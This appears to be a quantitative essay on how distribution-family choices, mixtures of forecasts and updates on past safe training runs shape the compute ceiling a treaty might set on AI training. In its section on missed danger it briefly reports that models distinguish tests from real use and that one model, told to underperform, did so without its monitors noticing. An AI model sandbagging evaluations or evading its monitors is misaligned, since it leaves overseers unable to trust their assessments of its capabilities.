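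The disagreement can be much larger deeper in the tail. In *The Electron-Recoil Response Tail and the LZ High-Energy Event Background*, Bandyopadhyay, Ramasamy and TP (2026) studied a background estimate from LUX-ZEPLIN, an underground detector that searches for dark matter. The experiment had recorded one unusual event, whose significance depends on how often background produces something similar. In their reconstruction of the experiment's model, the probability of a background event of the same energy was about one in ten million. They built other distributions with exactly the same mean, variance and skewness, and with 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles that agreed to about 1%, but the tail probabilities differed by a factor of more than 100,000.

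A tolerance of 1% is nowhere near that far into the tail, and in Table 1 the lognormal and the log-Cauchy differ only tenfold at 10^24 FLOP. But the physicists had far more information to match than a compute forecaster has. They also stress that their distributions are counterexamples, not rival theories of the detector. Similarly, the spread of ceilings in Table 2 is not a confidence interval, because nobody has assigned probabilities to the families, and someone could easily invent a sixth family with a ceiling outside that range.

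### How little separates the curves in the middle

Asking the forecaster for her lower quartile, which lies in the part of the curve she understands, is unlikely to identify the right family. The quartile would be 10^26.95 FLOP under the lognormal and 10^27.07 FLOP under the log-Student-t, which differ by a factor of 1.3. To choose between them, she would have to know whether her probability for 10^27 FLOP is 26% or 24%. Yet the choice changes her 1% ceiling by a factor of about 80.

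Gosling examines this difficulty with an invented expert whose beliefs follow a normal curve exactly. She reports her median, quartiles, and 10% and 90% quantiles. He then allows each stated probability to be off by up to 2.5 percentage points and each value to vary within a range up to about a tenth of a standard deviation wide. Within those errors, a Cauchy curve fits her answers as well as the normal curve does. People who elicit forecasts often expect a precision of only five percentage points, so his allowance is not especially generous. He advises checking how sensitive the result is to the tail and showing the expert what the fitted curve implies so that she can object.

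That advice is useful here because a forecaster can recognise some tails as wrong even if she can't draw the right one.

### The log-Cauchy's 1% ceiling

The log-Cauchy ceiling at 1% is 10^7.3 FLOP, or about 21 million operations, and a treaty with this ceiling would outlaw practically all machine learning. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Learning in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) gives the speed of a Samsung Galaxy S6 phone as 34 billion operations per second, so the phone could reach that ceiling in less than a thousandth of a second. According to *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), the record-setting models of 1952 to 2009 ranged from about 10^5 to 3 × 10^14 FLOP. With steady exponential growth over that period, the record would have passed 10^7.3 in the mid-1960s.

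The forecaster gave a probability of 10% at 10^26 operations, and the figure of 21 million operations comes from the formula. Cutting the risk from 10% to 1% requires going about ten times as far below the median, so a distance of two orders of magnitude becomes almost 21. The curve also gives a 0.7% probability that a single operation is enough, so no ceiling, however low, satisfies a tolerance of 0.1%. The exponent of −179 in Table 2 therefore has no physical meaning.

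Any forecaster shown this would reject the log-Cauchy curve, but some of its numbers are reasonable. A sensible person could believe its 5.1% probability at 10^24 FLOP, and its 5% ceiling of 10^23.9 FLOP is close to MIRI's actual proposal. Only the far tail is absurd. If the forecaster removed everything below 10^20 FLOP and rescaled the rest, the 1% ceiling would rise to 10^22.2 FLOP, near the log-Student-t's 10^22.5, but she would need evidence for that cut.

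The Student-t family spans the range between the lognormal and the log-Cauchy. With the same three quantiles, the 1% ceiling is 10^24.0 for ten degrees of freedom, 10^23.4 for five, 10^22.5 for three, 10^20.6 for two and 10^7.3 for one. Most of the drop occurs between two degrees of freedom and one. Even if a planner rules out the log-Cauchy, the ceilings from curves that are not obviously unreasonable still differ by three or four orders of magnitude.

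### What the fit holds fixed

So far every curve has matched the same 10% and 90% quantiles. That is a choice too, and other choices change the comparison.

Suppose the forecaster had instead named 10^23 and 10^33 FLOP as the lowest and highest values she considered possible, and an analyst had drawn a log-uniform distribution between them. The median is still 10^28, but the accepted risk with a ceiling at 10^24 is now 10%, compared with zero for the log-uniform in Table 1 and 5.1% for the log-Cauchy. Moving the endpoints changes the log-uniform from the family with the lowest risk at this ceiling to the one with the highest, and lowers its 1% ceiling from 10^25.55 to 10^23.1.

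The wider log-uniform represents different beliefs, because it puts 30% of the probability below 10^26 and the original forecaster put 10% there. But a reader who knows only that two analysts agreed on a median of 10^28, and that one used a log-uniform and the other a lognormal, can't tell which distribution gives the higher ceiling.

Smaller differences in convention matter as well. The log-Student-t in Table 2 matches the lognormal at the 10% and 90% quantiles and has a 1% ceiling of 10^22.5. If it matched the lognormal's quartiles, the ceiling would be 10^21.8. If it matched the lognormal's standard deviation, the ceiling would be 10^23.9, and most of the difference from the lognormal's 10^24.4 would disappear. This happens because a heavy tail adds a lot to the standard deviation, so holding the standard deviation fixed forces the rest of the curve to be narrower. The 10% quantile then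 rises to 10^26.5, which contradicts what the forecaster said. (A log-Cauchy has no finite standard deviation, so this convention can't handle it at all.)

Matching quantiles seems better for setting ceilings, because a forecaster can state a 10% quantile and notice when a curve doesn't match it, while few people have an intuition for the standard deviation of a logarithm.

### Family compared with median and spread

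People usually argue about the median of an AI forecast, and sometimes about how wide the uncertainty should be. Table 3 uses the example to compare the effects of those disagreements with the effect of a disagreement about the distribution family. It starts from the lognormal and changes one thing at a time. Moving the median shifts the whole curve by one order of magnitude. Widening the spread by half raises s from 1.56 to 2.34, which moves the 10% and 90% quantiles out to 10^25 and 10^31. Changing the family keeps the original three quantiles.

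Table 3. Change in the ceiling relative to the lognormal, in orders of magnitude

| Change | 10% | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median one order of magnitude lower | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Spread wider by half | −1.0 | −1.3 | −1.8 | −2.4 |
| Log-uniform | 0 | +0.3 | +1.2 | +2.3 |
| Log-logistic | 0 | −0.1 | −0.6 | −1.5 |
| Log-Student-t (ν = 3) | 0 | −0.3 | −1.9 | −7.7 |
| Log-Cauchy | 0 | −1.5 | −17.0 | no ceiling possible |

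At a tolerance of 5%, a planner should mostly argue about the median and the spread, because switching family moves the ceiling by at most a third of an order of magnitude, except with the log-Cauchy. At 1%, switching from a lognormal to a log-Student-t lowers the ceiling by slightly more than widening the spread by half does, and by almost twice as many orders of magnitude as lowering the median tenfold. At 0.1%, that switch has a larger effect than the other two changes combined. Switching to a log-logistic has a much smaller effect, and at 1% it matters less than lowering the median tenfold. Whether the family matters most at 1% therefore depends on which families are compared.

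Shifting the median moves the ceiling by the same amount under every family, but the effect of changing the spread depends on the tail. Widening the spread by half lowers the 1% ceiling by 1.2 orders of magnitude under the log-uniform, 2.1 under the log-logistic, 2.8 under the log-Student-t and 10.3 under the log-Cauchy.

A cautious planner can't reproduce the heavy-tailed curve by widening the lognormal, because no single value of s matches both its middle and its tail. To match the log-Student-t's 1% ceiling, she would have to widen the lognormal by 53%. The 10% quantile would then drop to about 10^25, an order of magnitude below the forecaster's own figure, and the 0.1% ceiling would be 10^20.6, still five orders of magnitude above the log-Student-t's.

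Fitting a distribution family can also lower the ceiling when a forecaster raises her median. Suppose she raises her median from 10^28 to 10^29 after reading reassuring research, but leaves her 10% quantile at 10^26 because the research doesn't address low-compute routes to danger. Refitting a lognormal to those two numbers gives a spread of 2.34, and the 1% ceiling falls from 10^24.4 to 10^23.6. Under a log-Student-t it falls from 10^22.5 to 10^20.7. The ceilings fall because the wider gap between her median and her 10% quantile stretches the fitted lower tail, even though nothing in the research suggested that low amounts of compute were more dangerous.

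## How published compute estimates shaped their lower tails

Forecasters who publish compute estimates usually build a distribution out of parts rather than fitting one formula to a few quantiles. The probability they assign to low compute is usually a by-product of choices they made for other reasons. The best-known estimates date from 2020 to 2023 and concern transformative AI or artificial general intelligence (AGI), not danger as such. AI could become dangerous well before it transformed the economy, so the compute at which it becomes dangerous may be lower than any of these estimates.

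### A mixture of biological anchors

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms. She set out six hypotheses that tie the requirement to biology, gave each a probability distribution, and took a weighted average of the distributions.

Table 4. Cotra's hypotheses, with medians before her adjustment for the absence of transformative AI

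| Hypothesis | Basis | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor | Computation in one human brain from birth to age 32 | 10^27 | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | Roughly brain-sized network, 1 to 1,000 seconds per data point | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome anchor | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | Same network, up to 12 days per data point | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
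| Long-horizon network | Same network, up to 32 years per data point | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution anchor | Computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | not estimated | 10% |

The three network hypotheses differ only in how many seconds of experience each data point contains. Cotra calls this the horizon, which is roughly how long a model must act before anyone can tell whether it acted well. The horizon was her largest source of uncertainty.

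Cotra says the weights depend on intuitions that may differ from person to person. She gave the lifetime anchor only 5%, partly because machine learning needs many more examples than people do, and partly because companies could already afford training runs close to that size and would have had strong reasons to try them.

A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP per second for a billion seconds performs 10^24 FLOP in total, which happens to be MIRI's proposed ceiling. Cotra set the median of her lifetime anchor three orders of magnitude higher, a shift whose size she chose "somewhat arbitrarily". She had three reasons for moving it up. Existing models already needed far more experience than a person gets; the language model GPT-3, for example, was trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of text. Babies may also start with useful knowledge from evolution. Finally, a colleague's brief comparison had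 found that human-made artefacts tend to cost three to five orders of magnitude more to manufacture than their natural counterparts.

Cotra also skewed the two outermost anchors towards each other. The lifetime anchor has a long tail at high compute, in case a thousand lifetimes are not enough. The evolution anchor has a long tail at low compute, since researchers might need much less computation than natural selection did.

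That left skew sounds like a decision about the lower tail, but it hardly matters at the levels a treaty would use. The evolution anchor's median is 17 orders of magnitude above 10^24 FLOP. Cotra's skewed factor has a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude, and even the most lopsided curve of its type puts only 0.6% of its probability 17 orders below the median. At a weight of 10%, this adds 0.06 percentage points to the total. (Her uncertainty about the size of the anchor itself would add a little more.)

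### Why the lowest components set the lower tail

Averaging distributions means averaging their cumulative probabilities. With weights w₁, w₂ and so on,

F(x) = w₁F₁(x) + w₂F₂(x) + … + wₙFₙ(x).

Suppose component 1 is the lowest, in the sense that every ratio Fᵢ(x)/F₁(x) shrinks to zero as x falls. Dividing both sides by w₁F₁(x) gives

F(x) / (w₁F₁(x)) = 1 + (w₂/w₁)(F₂(x)/F₁(x)) + … + (wₙ/w₁)(Fₙ(x)/F₁(x)).

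Everything after the 1 vanishes at low compute, so F(x) ≈ w₁F₁(x). For a small tolerance ε the ceiling is therefore about

x ≈ F₁⁻¹(ε/w₁).

If the lifetime anchor has a weight of 5% and the other components contribute little, the 1% ceiling lies at the anchor's 20% quantile. People can then estimate a fairly ordinary quantile of a single hypothesis instead of an extreme quantile of the whole distribution, which they may find easier, but the answer now depends on the weight. The approximation fails at a tolerance of 5% or more, because the lifetime anchor can contribute at most 5% and the short-horizon network starts to matter.

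A simplified version of Cotra's mixture gives each hypothesis a lognormal distribution with her median and a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude, and puts the "none of these" case far above all of them. It leaves out the skews in her distributions and the cut she made at the low end because nobody had yet trained a transformative model. Its overall median is 10^35 FLOP, close to hers.

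Table 5. Effect of single changes to the simplified mixture

| Change | Probability below 10^24 | 1% ceiling | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 10^24.0 | 10^35.0 |
| Lifetime weight 0 instead of 5% | 0.2% | 10^25.9 | 10^35.3 |
| Lifetime weight 10% instead of 5% | 1.8% | 10^23.0 | 10^34.7 |
| Lifetime median 10^25 instead of 10^27 | 2.1% | 10^22.4 | 10^35.0 |
| Medium-horizon median 10^37.5 instead of 10^34.5 | 1.0% | 10^24.0 | 10^36.6 |

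(Changes in the lifetime weight come out of the medium-horizon weight.)

Making the most heavily weighted hypothesis require a thousand times more compute raises the mixture's median by 1.6 orders of magnitude, but the 1% ceiling does not change. Lowering the lifetime anchor's median from 10^27 to 10^25 lowers the ceiling by 1.6 orders of magnitude and leaves the mixture's median unchanged. A reader who checks only whether the median looks sensible would therefore miss the choice that most affects the ceiling.

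The component with the lowest median does not always dominate the lower tail. A wider lognormal has more probability than a narrower one far enough down the tail, however high its median. Which component dominates depends on how small a risk is tolerated, so computing each component's contribution at the proposed ceiling is more reliable than ranking them by median.

### A scaling law and the point it pivots on

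In 2023 Epoch AI published a forecasting model that starts from a scaling law instead of biology. Its premise is that a language model can do an expert's work once nobody can tell its writing from the expert's. The calculation runs roughly as follows:

1. Choose K, the number of tokens (word fragments) that a human judge must read to tell the two apart reliably. Epoch AI used a lognormal with 80% of its probability between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens, with the length of a scientific paper in mind.
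2. Choose S, the factor by which a human judge is slower than an ideal one. This is another lognormal, with a median of 53. An ideal judge then needs K/S tokens.
3. A scaling law predicts a model's error from its parameters N and training tokens D: L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. The part above E measures how far the model's predictions are from real text, and the fewer tokens an ideal judge needs, the larger it is. It must therefore fall to about S/K.
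4. Training compute C is proportional to N times D. With the best split between them, the error above E is proportional to C^(−γ), where γ = αβ/(α + β). Solving for compute gives log C = constant + (log K − log S)/γ.

With Epoch AI's central values of 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β, γ is about 0.154. Because the calculation divides by γ on the logarithmic scale, a tenfold disagreement about K or S changes the compute requirement by 6.5 orders of magnitude. The two lognormal distributions alone give the requirement a standard deviation of about seven orders of magnitude, and Epoch AI based both on polls of its staff. It calls S perhaps the most subjective input, because there was no reliable data on how quickly trained judges can spot a model's writing.

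Epoch AI gave α and β normal distributions, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. The result would be exactly lognormal if both were known, but dividing by an uncertain γ distorts the shape. At the median values of K and S, raising both exponents by one standard deviation lowers the compute requirement by about five orders of magnitude. So modest uncertainty about how fast error falls with scale adds a good deal of probability at low compute.

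The calculation gives an upper bound, because someone may find a cheaper method than imitating human writing. Epoch AI turned the bound into an estimate by shrinking every distance from 10^25 FLOP to 5/7 of its length. A requirement of 10^32 becomes 10^30, for example. In terms of the cumulative distribution,

F_new(x) = F_old(25 + (7/5)(x − 25)).

Epoch AI's purpose was to put more probability on lower values, and above 10^25 the formula does that. At exactly 10^25 it changes nothing. Below 10^25 it works backwards: F_new(24) equals F_old(23.6), so the accepted risk at a ceiling of 10^24 goes down. The pivot was about the size of the largest training run at the time, a natural reference point for forecasting when transformative AI arrives. For setting a ceiling at 10^24 it is an awkward one, since a correction for overestimating the requirement ought not to make low ceilings look safer.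 (Epoch AI made a separate adjustment for the fact that transformative AI had not yet appeared.)

Epoch AI's change log also records a bug, fixed on August 23, 2023, that had produced extremely low requirements in a small percentage of simulations. Such an error hardly affects the median, but if 1% of simulations wrongly return tiny requirements, a ceiling set at a 1% tolerance drops to the level of those faulty values. Anyone who takes a ceiling from a simulation should check that each run in the lowest 1% makes sense.

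### A centre and a spread

Barnett, who helped develop Epoch AI's approach, stated his own view more simply in Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* (2023). His distribution is centred near 10^32 FLOP, with a standard deviation of about three orders of magnitude. Treated as a lognormal, as in the earlier example, it puts 0.4% of the probability below 10^24 FLOP and 2.3% below 10^26 FLOP.

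With the same centre and standard deviation, a log-logistic distribution puts 0.8% of its probability below 10^24, and a log-Student-t with three degrees of freedom puts 1.0% there. The three distributions with tails put similar shares below 10^26, between 2.0% and 2.6%. A log-uniform would start at 10^26.8 and put nothing below either level.

Rounding the standard deviation affects the lower tail about as much as the choice of distribution family does. Standard deviations of 2.6 and 3.4 orders of magnitude both round to three, but under a lognormal they put 0.1% and 0.9% of the probability below 10^24 FLOP. Barnett had no reason to be more exact because he was forecasting when transformative AI would arrive, but someone using his numbers to justify a compute ceiling needs a more precise standard deviation.

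Barnett's definition of the compute requirement is also poorly suited to setting a ceiling. He defines the requirement as the size of the largest training run in the year before transformative AI, assuming nobody acts to delay it. That run could be much larger than necessary, so even if dangerous AI and transformative AI were the same thing, the compute at which AI becomes dangerous would be more likely to be low than his distribution implies.

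### Trials that start at a chosen point

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) sets aside nearly everything known about how AI works. It treats research as a series of trials, each with the same unknown chance of producing AGI, meaning software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a person. In one version, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of compute anyone has used to develop an AI system.

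His uncertainty about the chance of success leads to a beta-geometric distribution. In the version he mostly uses, the probability that trial n is the first to succeed is approximately

P(n) ≈ β/(β + n)²,

where β is the median number of trials. This is highest at the first trial and falls from there. Adding up the first n trials gives n/(β + n). Every order of magnitude contains the same number of 1% increases, so the result carries over directly to X:

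F(x) = d/(d + h),

where d is the distance above the starting point and h is the distance from the starting point to the median, both in orders of magnitude.

The starting point therefore acts as a floor. Davidson argued in one variant that developers would have to run an AGI for at least two weeks to find its faults, and two weeks of a brain's computation is about 10^21 FLOP. He put the median at the 10^41 FLOP of evolution, which makes h equal to 20. Before counting any failed trials, this puts 4.8% of the probability below 10^22 FLOP and 13% below 10^24, and the 1% ceiling is 10^21.2. If he had required 20 weeks of debugging instead of two, the ceiling would have risen by almost exactly one order of magnitude.

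Davidson's overall estimate averages several such rules, some of which count years or researchers instead of compute. He reweights them by how well they predicted the lack of AGI so far. As in other mixtures, the rules with the highest chance of success on the first trial contribute most of the early probability, until failures reduce their weight.

He argued that a different family of distributions would change his main result, an 8% probability of AGI by 2036, by less than a factor of two. That seems reasonable for a 16-year window that opens 64 years after the starting point. He did not extend this argument to the earliest trials, where he thought the beta-geometric distribution gave unrealistically high probabilities, since it makes AGI more likely in 1957 than in 1970. To address this, he proposed a model in which AGI requires several independent achievements.

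In the compute example, that remedy changes the probability by more than a factor of two far into the lower tail. Requiring two equally difficult achievements instead of one, while keeping the same median, lowers the probability below 10^24 from 13% to 7%, which is within a factor of two. It lowers the probability below 10^22 from 4.8% to 1.2%, a factor of four. Near the starting point, the probability is proportional to d for one achievement, d² for two and d³ for three, so each added requirement thins the lower tail further.

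### Moving probability down from above

In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, Kokotajlo (2021) asked what researchers could have built by 2020 if computers had become a trillion times faster in 2016. Training runs of 10^23 FLOP would have become runs of 10^35. He sketched five projects, including a brain-sized network trained on tens of thousands of games, a language model with 10^17 parameters, and a simulation of evolution with shortcuts. He was 90% confident that this speedup would have led to transformative AI by the end of 2020, while Cotra's distribution implied a probability of about 50%.

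In a footnote, he calculated how a more moderate answer of 80% would change her distribution. He moved 30 percentage points of probability from above 10^35 to below it, in proportion to the probability already there. This multiplied the probabilities below 10^35 by 80/50, or 1.6. The compute level that originally had 30% of the probability below it then had 48%, which brought the median date for transformative AI forward by about ten years, to the early 2040s.

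The probability above 10^35 shrinks to 0.4 times its old value, so the curve drops by a factor of four at that point. Kokotajlo called this result "obviously silly". He argued that someone who accepts 80% should have a curve that tapers off before 10^35, with still more of its probability at lower compute.

Reviewers of the post objected that projects needing 10^35 FLOP are no evidence about whether 10^29 FLOP would be enough. One of them argued that showing a trillion dollars would be enough to build something is no reason to think a million would be.

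Kokotajlo replied with the example of someone who is guessing how many tons of steel a local bridge will take and considers anything from 10^2 to 10^9 possible. When she learns that the longest bridge in the world took 450,000 tons, he argued, she should rule out the guesses above that and spread their probability over all the others, including the low ones. He also gave the argument against steep drops that he made to Carlsmith.

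Another commenter replied that spreading the probability proportionally is not always right, and gave an example with two coins. You score one point if the first coin lands heads. If it lands tails, you score two points if the second coin lands heads and three if it lands tails. The probabilities of one, two and three points are 50%, 25% and 25%. Learning that the second coin landed heads rules out three points. Proportional spreading would then raise the probability of one point to 67%, but it should stay at 50% because the two flips are independent.

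The same could hold for compute. If someone's probability for 10^27 FLOP rests entirely on an unexpected breakthrough, learning that 10^35 is enough without one need not change it. Spreading the probability in proportion is exactly right only if the thought experiment is evidence only about whether the requirement is above or below 10^35. The commenter expected the right answer to be between spreading in proportion and leaving the low end alone. Kokotajlo thought the low end could gain more than its proportional share, because his projects would work almost as well with 10^34 or 10^33 FLOP, which also makes requirements just under 10^35 less likely.

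This dispute affects a ceiling less than its length suggests. In the simplified version of Cotra's mixture, full proportional spreading raises the probability of values below 10^24 from 1.0% to 1.6% and lowers the 1% ceiling from 10^24.0 to 10^23.2. Doubling the weight of the lifetime anchor has a slightly larger effect. Only Kokotajlo's stronger claim, that the low end should gain more than a proportional share, could move the ceiling much further.

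### How Cotra's estimate had fared by 2026

Cotra combined her compute distribution with forecasts of spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress, and arrived at dates centred on the 2050s. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander found that much of the result had held up, including the forecasts of spending and the price of compute. The main error was in algorithmic progress. Cotra had assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, but the actual rate was about 200%. Effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra compute, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold.

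Cotra's figure for algorithmic progress came mainly from one paper on image classification, and she lowered it because researchers had been optimising that benchmark directly. Later work showed that measured progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Image classification was an easy task, and researchers had already made most of the easiest improvements. Cotra said she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model.

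The same error affects the risk of a fixed ceiling. Six years of 30% annual improvements amount to 0.7 orders of magnitude of compute, and six years of 200% annual improvements amount to 2.9. In the simplified mixture, a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP carries a 1.0% risk with 2020 algorithms. By 2026 it would carry 1.5% at the slower rate and 4.4% at the faster one, ignoring anything learned since from the models people have trained. A planner who had the 2020 distribution right but assumed the slower rate when the faster one was correct would have underestimated the 2026 risk by a factor of about three.

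Cotra's report gave less than a 10% chance to AI timelines as short as the median forecast at the time Alexander wrote. This is limited evidence against her estimate, because it compares one forecast with another, and events with a 10% probability do happen. Still, her early tail may have been too thin. Alexander cites the researcher Marius Hobbhahn, who had pointed out that her model used single values for variables such as algorithmic progress where it should have used distributions. Her uncertainty about dates came largely from her uncertainty about compute requirements, and none of it came from algorithmic progress, the input that turned out to matter most.

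Alexander also notes that removing every anchor except the central one, a brain-like network with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the estimate, because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. They don't cancel out in the lower tail, so removing them changes it much more. If the simplified mixture keeps only the medium-horizon hypothesis, the median falls from 10^35.0 to 10^34.5 FLOP, while the 1% ceiling rises from 10^24.0 to 10^27.5 FLOP.

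## What safe training runs so far say about the lower tail

Developers have already trained models at low levels of compute without causing a catastrophe, which is the most direct evidence about the lower tail. Epoch AI's database lists more than 3,200 machine learning systems since 1950. Epoch AI warns that at levels well below the largest runs, such as 10^23 FLOP, the number of published models could easily be four times its projections. Anyone who assigns substantial probability to danger at such levels needs to explain why no catastrophe has happened yet.

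The forecaster behind the five distributions gave her quantiles without considering this evidence, so it can still be applied to her curves. (Someone whose 10% quantile already reflects it would be counting it twice.)

### Cutting the distribution off

The simplest method is to choose a level 10^c that past runs have shown to be safe, remove all the probability below it, and rescale the rest so that it adds up to 1:

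F_c(x) = (F(x) − F(c)) / (1 − F(c)) for x ≥ c.

The log-Cauchy has 3.4% of its probability below 10^22 FLOP. Excluding that range raises its 1% ceiling from 10^7.3 to 10^23.3 FLOP. The lognormal has only 0.006% of its probability there, so its ceiling stays at 10^24.4 FLOP. The gap between the two ceilings shrinks from 17 orders of magnitude to about one.

Table 6. 1% ceiling after a hard cut-off, as an exponent of ten

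| Family | No cut | Cut at 10^22 | Cut at 10^24 | Cut at 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform | 25.55 | 25.55 | 25.55 | 26.05 |
| Lognormal | 24.4 | 24.4 | 24.6 | 26.1 |
| Log-logistic | 23.8 | 23.9 | 24.5 | 26.1 |
| Log-Student-t (ν = 3) | 22.5 | 23.6 | 24.5 | 26.1 |
| Log-Cauchy | 7.3 | 23.3 | 24.6 | 26.2 |

With the cut at 10^24, the four families that have lower tails agree to within about 0.1 orders of magnitude. For a small tolerance ε, the ceiling is roughly

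c + ε(1 − F(c))/f(c),

where f(c) is the slope of F at the cut. The four slopes at 10^24 are all between 1.0 and 1.4 percentage points per order of magnitude. The curves differ mainly in how much probability they have further down, and the cut discards that part.

The cut that produces this agreement is a hand-chosen floor, like the one that nearly determines the log-uniform's ceiling. It assumes certainty that no lower level of compute could make AI dangerous, so the resulting ceiling can never be lower than the cut. A planner who cut at the compute of Grok 4, the largest run with a public estimate, would conclude that every ceiling up to 5 × 10^26 FLOP carries no risk.

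### Allowing for missed danger

Past runs could have had enough compute without anybody seeing a danger. Write x₀ for the logarithm of the largest run so far, and d for the probability of seeing no danger even though danger-onset compute is at or below x₀. If the onset is above x₀, nobody could have seen a danger, so the probability of seeing none is 1. The total probability of seeing none is therefore

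d · F(x₀) + 1 · (1 − F(x₀)) = 1 − (1 − d)F(x₀).

By Bayes' rule, the updated probability for any x at or below x₀ is

F_new(x) = d · F(x) / (1 − (1 − d)F(x₀)).

With d = 0.1 and x₀ = 27, slightly above Grok 4, the numerator shrinks tenfold. The denominator is also below 1, so the lower tail shrinks by a factor of seven to eight, depending on the family. The update multiplies each family's whole lower tail by one number, so the tail keeps its shape. At a ceiling of 10^24, the lognormal's accepted risk falls from 0.52% to 0.07% and the log-Cauchy's from 5.1% to 0.6%. The log-Cauchy's risk was 9.9 times the lognormal's before the update and is 9.1 times afterwards.

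The 1% ceilings nevertheless move close together, to between 10^25.6 and 10^25.9 for all five families. They do so because the 1% quantile after the update was the 7% or 8% quantile before it, which is near the 10% quantile the forecaster supplied. At a tolerance of 0.1%, the ceilings differ widely again, at 10^24.2 under the lognormal, 10^21.9 under the log-Student-t and 10^3.2 under the log-Cauchy.

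All of this depends on d. With d = 0.5 instead of 0.1, the log-Cauchy's 1% ceiling is 10^16.6 and the lognormal's is 10^24.7.

There are two reasons not to make d tiny. A developer who used enough compute with a mediocre recipe would have produced a harmless model. Testers can also miss dangerous capabilities. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, which could let such capabilities go undetected before release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when the company told its GPT-6 Astra model to underperform in tests, the model could do so without its monitors noticing.

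A long list of safe runs also doesn't make d tiny by itself, because the runs may not be independent. If each of 100 runs had an independent 50% chance of revealing the danger, the chance of all of them missing it would be negligible. But developers share methods, data and tests, and if they all lacked the same ingredient, the hundredth safe run would add almost no evidence beyond the first.

A single value of d for all compute levels is still too crude. If 10^12 FLOP were enough, anyone with a phone could have found the dangerous system by chance, whereas only a handful of developers have trained with more than 10^26. It therefore seems reasonable for d to fall as the supposed onset falls. The update then multiplies the probability density at each compute level x by d(x) and rescales the result. Two published estimates do this, but for transformative AI rather than for danger as such.

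### Cotra's truncation

In 2020, Cotra used AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, as her reference point. Training it took about 10^23 FLOP and cost around a million dollars. She reasoned that if that much compute, or a few orders of magnitude more, had been enough to train transformative AI, some company would probably have done so, or at least trained a model with a massive economic impact. She called this an "efficient markets" argument.

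She treated it as perfect evidence against requirements below 10^23 FLOP and no evidence against those above 10^27, with a straight line on the logarithmic scale in between:

d(x) = 0 below 23, (x − 23)/4 from 23 to 27, and 1 above 27.

This removed about 30% of the probability in the lifetime anchor, about 10% in the short-horizon network, and less than 5% in each of the others. Cotra also treated the loss as evidence against the lifetime anchor as a whole, which helped to justify giving it a weight of only 5%. She estimated that this reduced the weight by almost a factor of two, although a 30% loss strictly multiplies it by about 0.7 before rescaling.

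In the simplified version of her mixture, applying the truncation to each hypothesis and keeping her weights lowers the probability assigned to values below 10^24 from 1.0% to 0.08%. This raises the 1% ceiling from 10^24.0 to 10^25.7.

Her argument is weaker for dangerous AI than for transformative AI. Companies have a strong incentive to find a model that would transform the economy, and customers would notice it. Companies earn little by showing that a model could teach someone to make weapons, and a developer who discovered this might not disclose it. The argument applies better to capabilities that are both dangerous and profitable, such as automating AI research.

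### Epoch AI's Poisson update

In its 2023 forecasting model, Epoch AI treated the arrival of transformative AI as a Poisson process, in which an event can happen at any moment at some average rate. If the compute requirement is R FLOP and developers train at C FLOP, that rate is (C/R)^0.3 per year, or once a year on average when C equals R.

Epoch AI summarised the history of training as eight years at 10^17 FLOP, two years at 10^23 and one year at 10^25. The probability of no arrival in all that time is

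d(R) = exp(−[8(10^17/R)^0.3 + 2(10^23/R)^0.3 + (10^25/R)^0.3]).

This is 0.2% for a requirement of 10^23 FLOP, 4.7% for 10^24, 22% for 10^25 and 68% for 10^27. Unlike Cotra's truncation, the update never reduces a probability to zero, and it lowers the probability of requirements well above the largest run. This is because a run with less compute than R can succeed by luck in the model, so R is not a sharp threshold like danger-onset compute.

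Epoch AI fixed the exponent at 0.3, reasoning that it only determines how smooth the update is. That smoothness matters a great deal to someone setting a ceiling, because with an exponent of 1, d at 10^24 would be about 0.004% instead of 4.7%.

Table 7 applies each update to the five-distribution example.

Table 7. Accepted risk at a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP after each update

| Update | Lognormal | Log-Cauchy | Ratio |
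|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52% | 5.1% | 9.9 |
| Hard cut at 10^22 | 0.51% | 1.8% | 3.4 |
| Constant d = 0.1, largest run 10^27 | 0.07% | 0.61% | 9.1 |
| Cotra's truncation | 0.08% | 0.15% | 1.9 |
| Epoch AI's Poisson update | 0.01% | 0.03% | 1.8 |

Under the lognormal, a constant d and Cotra's truncation give almost the same risk, but under the log-Cauchy, the truncation lowers the risk much more than a constant d does. The choice of distribution family matters much less when d falls towards zero at low compute than when d levels off. A forecaster who thinks all past runs might share one blind spot should let d level off.

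### How better algorithms weaken the evidence

A safe training run is evidence about the algorithms its developers used. If researchers later find methods that need a tenth of the compute, the compute at which AI becomes dangerous also falls by a factor of ten, and a run at 10^24 FLOP with the new methods is comparable to an earlier run at 10^25 FLOP.

The newest range of estimates is in *The Closing Window* (2026) by Peter Barnett of MIRI, who is not the Epoch AI forecaster of the same surname. He cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, or 0.48 to 1.78 orders of magnitude. The slow end matches the 200% annual improvement that Alexander used in his review of Cotra's forecast. The requirement falls by one order of magnitude every 25 months at the slow end and in less than seven months at the fast end.

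A cut-off therefore has to move down over time. Suppose that runs of 10^24 FLOP in 2022 had proved that this amount was safe with that year's algorithms. By 2026 the same runs would rule out only requirements below 10^22.1 FLOP at the slow rate and 10^16.9 at the fast one.

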